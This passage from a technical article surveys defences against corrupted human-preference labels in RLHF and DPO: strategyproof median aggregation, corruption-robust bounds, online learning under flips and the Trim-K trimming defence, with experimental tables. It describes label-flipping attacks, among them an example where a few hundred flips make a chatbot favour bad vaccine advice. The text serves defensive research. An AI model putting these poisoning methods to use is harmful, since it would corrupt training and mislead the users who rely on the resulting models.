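Another proposal is to combine people's judgements using a strategyproof rule, which is one where nobody can get a result they prefer by lying. Averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose five annotators say how long an answer should be, and their honest preferences are 100, 120, 150, 200 and 250 words. The average is 164 words, but the last annotator can raise it to exactly 250 by claiming to want 680.

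The median of the same preferences is 150 words. If the annotator who wants 250 words reports 680 instead, the median doesn't change, and reporting less than 150 moves it further from what that annotator wants. The same argument applies to the other four annotators, provided each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal.

A majority vote on a single pair is strategyproof too, since an annotator who votes for the answer they think is worse can only help it win. RLHF loses this property because the reward model learns from all the pairs together. An annotator who wants shorter answers could choose the shorter one in every pair, even when they think the longer one is better, to increase the reward for brevity. To prevent this, a developer could train a separate reward model for each annotator and use the median of the models' scores. But if 40 annotators split 40,000 pairs, each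 model would have only 1,000 labels, and its random errors would be roughly six times as large as if it were trained on all 40,000.

The median also ignores how far each answer is from the result. If three annotators want 100 words and two want 400, the median is 100, and it would still be 100 if those two wanted 101. When all annotators are honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, a median needs about 57% more reports than an average to be equally precise.

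Using the median creates another problem when there are several qualities to weigh. If one of three annotators cares only about accuracy, another only about brevity and the third only about warmth, the median weight on each quality is zero. More general rules are also limited. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are three or more possible outcomes and people can have any preferences, a rule without randomness that can select any outcome and never rewards misreporting must let one person decide everything.

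Strategyproof rules also don't stop a malicious annotator from truthfully reporting a harmful preference, such as wanting the chatbot to give bad vaccine advice. The median limits the damage because malicious annotators, as long as they are a minority, can't move it outside the range of the other annotators' reports.

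## What can be guaranteed against a worst-case attacker?

An experiment can show that a defence stops one particular attack, but an attacker who knows the defence can try another. A guarantee covers every attack within a stated corruption budget, whatever method the attacker uses to choose the labels:

harm(A) ≤ B for every set A of at most K corrupted labels.

The bound B is useful only if it is small enough to rule out some harm that matters. The results so far also assume that rewards, or the policy's log-probabilities, depend linearly on a fixed list of features.

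### Learning from a corrupted dataset

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who reads the whole dataset and then changes a share ε of it in any way, including the answers as well as the labels. They measure harm as lost reward, meaning the average true reward of a good target policy minus that of the learned policy. Their method has three steps:

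1. Fit a reward model while leaving out the share ε of labels that fit worst. The algorithm alternates between choosing which labels to keep and refitting the model on them.
2. Collect every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the fitted one.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these reward functions.

When the data have enough variety, called coverage, the second step is unnecessary and the policy can train directly on the fitted rewards.

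Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and in every pair the more accurate answer is also longer. You then can't tell from the labels which quality people want. A few corrupted labels could greatly raise the weight on one feature and lower the weight on the other without making the remaining labels fit any worse. Uniform coverage prevents this by requiring that the differences between paired answers, taken across the dataset, cover every direction of the feature space. A constant ξ measures how large those differences are in the least-covered direction.

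Weaker conditions require the data to cover only what the target policy does. A dataset with no answers in Latin can meet them if the target policy never writes in Latin.

The vaccine example shows how demanding uniform coverage is. Suppose one feature is 1 for the better answer to a vaccine question and 0 for every other answer. Only 250 of the 40,000 pairs differ in this feature, so ξ is at most 0.00625. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so it covers at most 50 flips, fewer than the 200 that reversed the preference.

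### Why weaker coverage gives a square root

With uniform coverage, corrupted labels shift the gradient by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The loss also curves upwards in every direction, so a small shift in the gradient can move the weights only slightly. The resulting error is roughly proportional to ε/ξ.

Without uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues can prove only that the learned rewards fit the labels almost as well as the true rewards do, with a gap at most proportional to ε. Near its minimum, a loss grows with the square of the error. If the loss is x², coming within 0.01 of the minimum still allows x to be 0.1. The bound on lost reward therefore grows with √ε. Under one of the weaker coverage conditions, their algorithm has a weaker bound that grows with the fourth root of ε, because it must estimate gradients from repeated policy evaluations.

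Ignoring constants, 1% corruption gives 0.01 under a proportional bound and 0.1 under a square-root bound. But the bound for uniform coverage is only nearly proportional. Its exact dependence is ε · e^√(ln(1/ε)), and the extra factor matters at realistic corruption rates:

| Corrupted share | Exactly proportional | Uniform coverage, as proved | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
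| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At 1%, strong coverage hardly improves the bound. Its advantage grows as corruption becomes rarer.

The constants can also make a bound useless. In the second step, the algorithm keeps every reward function whose average log-likelihood per label is within about 6ε√d of the best fit, where d is the number of features and each answer counts as a single step. With 384 features and 1% corruption, this margin is 1.18. A reward function that scores all answers equally predicts each label with probability one half, so it is at most 0.69 worse than the best fit and the algorithm would have to keep it. The algorithm therefore couldn't rule out that people have no preferences at all.

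Even a small bound on average loss wouldn't rule out the vaccine attack. If 0.6% of prompts are about the vaccine, the worst possible answers to them lower the average reward by at most 0.6% of the reward range.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents, each with its own preference labels. It measures harm as the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The bound on this harm is again nearly proportional to ε under uniform coverage. It grows with √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium (where no agent gains by changing its policy alone) and each agent's possible departures from it. Computing the solution is intractable in both cases, but the paper gives a much faster algorithm that keeps the √ε bound for a looser kind of equilibrium.

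### When labels arrive during training

All of these results assume a fixed dataset. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead studies online learning, in which an agent acts, receives one comparison with a fixed reference, and updates its policy before the next round. The attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most C labels over T rounds.

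The agent tries to maximise the average reward in the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth count. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds, and the main part of the bound is

(d/κ) · √(T/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is the lowest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of the flips. Divided by T, the second term is proportional to the corrupted share of labels, C/T. With T = 6,000 and α = 0.2, the two terms are equal at about 35 flips, or 0.6% of the labels.

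The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons of behaviour it has little data on, where a false label could change the estimated rewards most. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the attacker can't influence the weight by flipping that label.

Ni and Lai tested this in a small simulated task with two reward features and nine strategies. With 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, the weighted method had an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 under four different attacks, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 without the weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the weighted one, because it allowed for less uncertainty. But with 80 flips, in all ten trials its confidence set failed to contain the true rewards. The guarantee also requires the developer to supply a valid upper limit on C, and assumes that the agent can find the best policy exactly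 in every round.

### Trimming the pairs that could do the most damage

Trim-K, a defence that Yang and colleagues propose, applies to DPO with log-linear policies. It uses the fixed gradient shift βv that a flip causes in such a policy, where v is the difference between the two answers' features. Trim-K gives each pair the score

s = β‖v‖,

which is the length of that shift. It removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The score is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label, so an attacker who changes only labels can't influence which pairs Trim-K removes. Trim-K also doesn't try to work out which labels are false.

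Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but lowers the weight of the K highest-scoring ones. In the main experiment, their weights ranged from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 at the cutoff.

The guarantee compares training on the trimmed, attacked data with ordinary DPO on the full, clean data. If N is the number of pairs and δ the highest score that remains after trimming, the difference between the two gradients has two parts:

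- **Clean-data bias.** Removing honest pairs changes the gradient even if nobody attacks, by at most (Kδ + the sum of the K removed scores)/N.
- **Surviving attack.** The attacker may have flipped up to K of the remaining pairs, which shifts the gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K).

With feature lists of length at most 1, no score exceeds 2β and the clean-data bias is at most 4βK/N.

### Does the bound show that trimming helps?

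Take β = 0.1, N = 60,000 and K = 600, so the attacker can flip 1% of the labels. Without a defence, 600 flips shift the average gradient by at most

600 × 0.2 / 60,000 = 0.002.

With Trim-K, the clean-data bias is at most 0.004 and the surviving attack adds at most another 0.002, for a total of about 0.006. The general bound is three times as large with the defence as without it.

The general bound for Trim-K can never be lower than the one for undefended DPO, whatever numbers are chosen. Without a defence, the shift an attacker can cause is at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and that same sum is part of the bound on clean-data bias. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank robust DPO methods.

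Trimming could still help if the actual clean-data bias is well below its bound. Suppose the 600 highest scores are all 0.2 and the rest are at most 0.05. The remaining attack can then shift the gradient by at most 0.0005. If the removed pairs had the same average gradient as the full clean dataset, there would be no clean-data bias, and Trim-K would cut the worst case to a quarter. But the general bound is still 0.003, and a developer who has only the attacked labels can't measure the actual bias.

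Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the policy. With β = 0.1 and 384 features, the curvature is at most about 0.000026, so a gradient shift of 0.006 gives a bound of about 230 on the distance between the two sets of weights. The bound on the KL divergence between the policies is then about 27,000, while the largest divergence in the main experiment was 1.08.

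Yang and colleagues also tested versions that increase the curvature by penalizing movement away from the starting weights. With their penalty strength of 0.001, the bound of 230 falls to about 6 plus nearly R, where R is the furthest training may move the weights from their starting values. Even without an attack, the penalty pulls the policy away from the clean DPO result.

### What the experiments add

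The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP and 384 fixed features from a small text model. The attacks flipped 30% of the labels, far more than most attackers could flip. One attack flipped random pairs, another flipped the highest-scoring pairs, and a third chose flips to push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training. The table shows the KL divergence, measured on 100 candidate answers per prompt, from the policy that DPO learned from clean data, so lower is better.

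| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

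Trim-K did very well against the attack on the highest-scoring pairs because it removed every flipped label. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes entirely from discarding data, since Trim-K had the same divergence when Yang and colleagues removed those pairs from clean data.

Trim-K was worse than no defence against the targeted attack. The 48,000 pairs it removed included only 42% of the flipped pairs, so the flip rate fell from 30% to just 25%, and many honest labels were lost. Adding the penalty helped much more, and trimming as well then improved the result slightly. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the data between training and use, did best against this attack, but it was about as far from the clean policy even when nobody attacked.

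Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, which broke its assumption of uniform flips.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, with flip rates from 5% to 30%. This time they measured the divergence on only the two answers in each test pair, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.

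| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

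With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty produced almost all of the improvement. On SHP it lowered the divergence from 0.110 to 0.043, and adding trimming lowered it only slightly further, to 0.039. With 5% flipped, already a large budget for a real attacker, both methods with the penalty were further from the clean policy than undefended DPO. Trim-K without the penalty didn't clearly beat DPO on any dataset at any flip rate.

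None of these attacks was designed to get around Trim-K. The guarantee covers an attacker who flips the highest-scoring pairs that remain after trimming, but the experiments don't show how much damage that would do.

The scores also depend on the quality of the features. In the main experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs had a score of zero, probably because the text was cut off before the two answers began to differ. Flipping those labels couldn't affect this model, but it could affect a language model that read the full answers.

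### Neural networks and unknown budgets

None of these results gives a guarantee for fine-tuning a full language model. The effect of flipping a label changes as a neural network trains, so the pairs that could do the most damage at the start may not be the most damaging later. The loss can also have many local minima, so a small shift in the gradient need not lead to a nearby policy. Nika and colleagues say they know of no robust method for fitting rewards that works beyond generalised linear models, the class that includes logistic regression.

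Yang and colleagues tried Trim-K on a neural network with eight hidden units and fixed text features as input. At a 30% flip rate, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. Adding the penalty lowered these to 0.141 and 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 training steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty further, to 0.106. This is encouraging for the combined method, but the network was very small and the proof doesn't cover it.

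The developer also has to know the corruption budget, which is a limit on the share or number of corrupted examples for the offline methods and on the number of flips for the online method. The guarantee no longer applies if this limit is too low, and Trim-K discards more honest data than necessary if it is too high.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose K from data. They fixed the targeted attack at 20% of labels and tried assumed budgets from 0% to 32%. For each method, they picked the budget that brought the policy closest to one trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack wouldn't have. Even with this comparison, only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets reached the 20% that the guarantee requires. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was nearly always to remove nothing.
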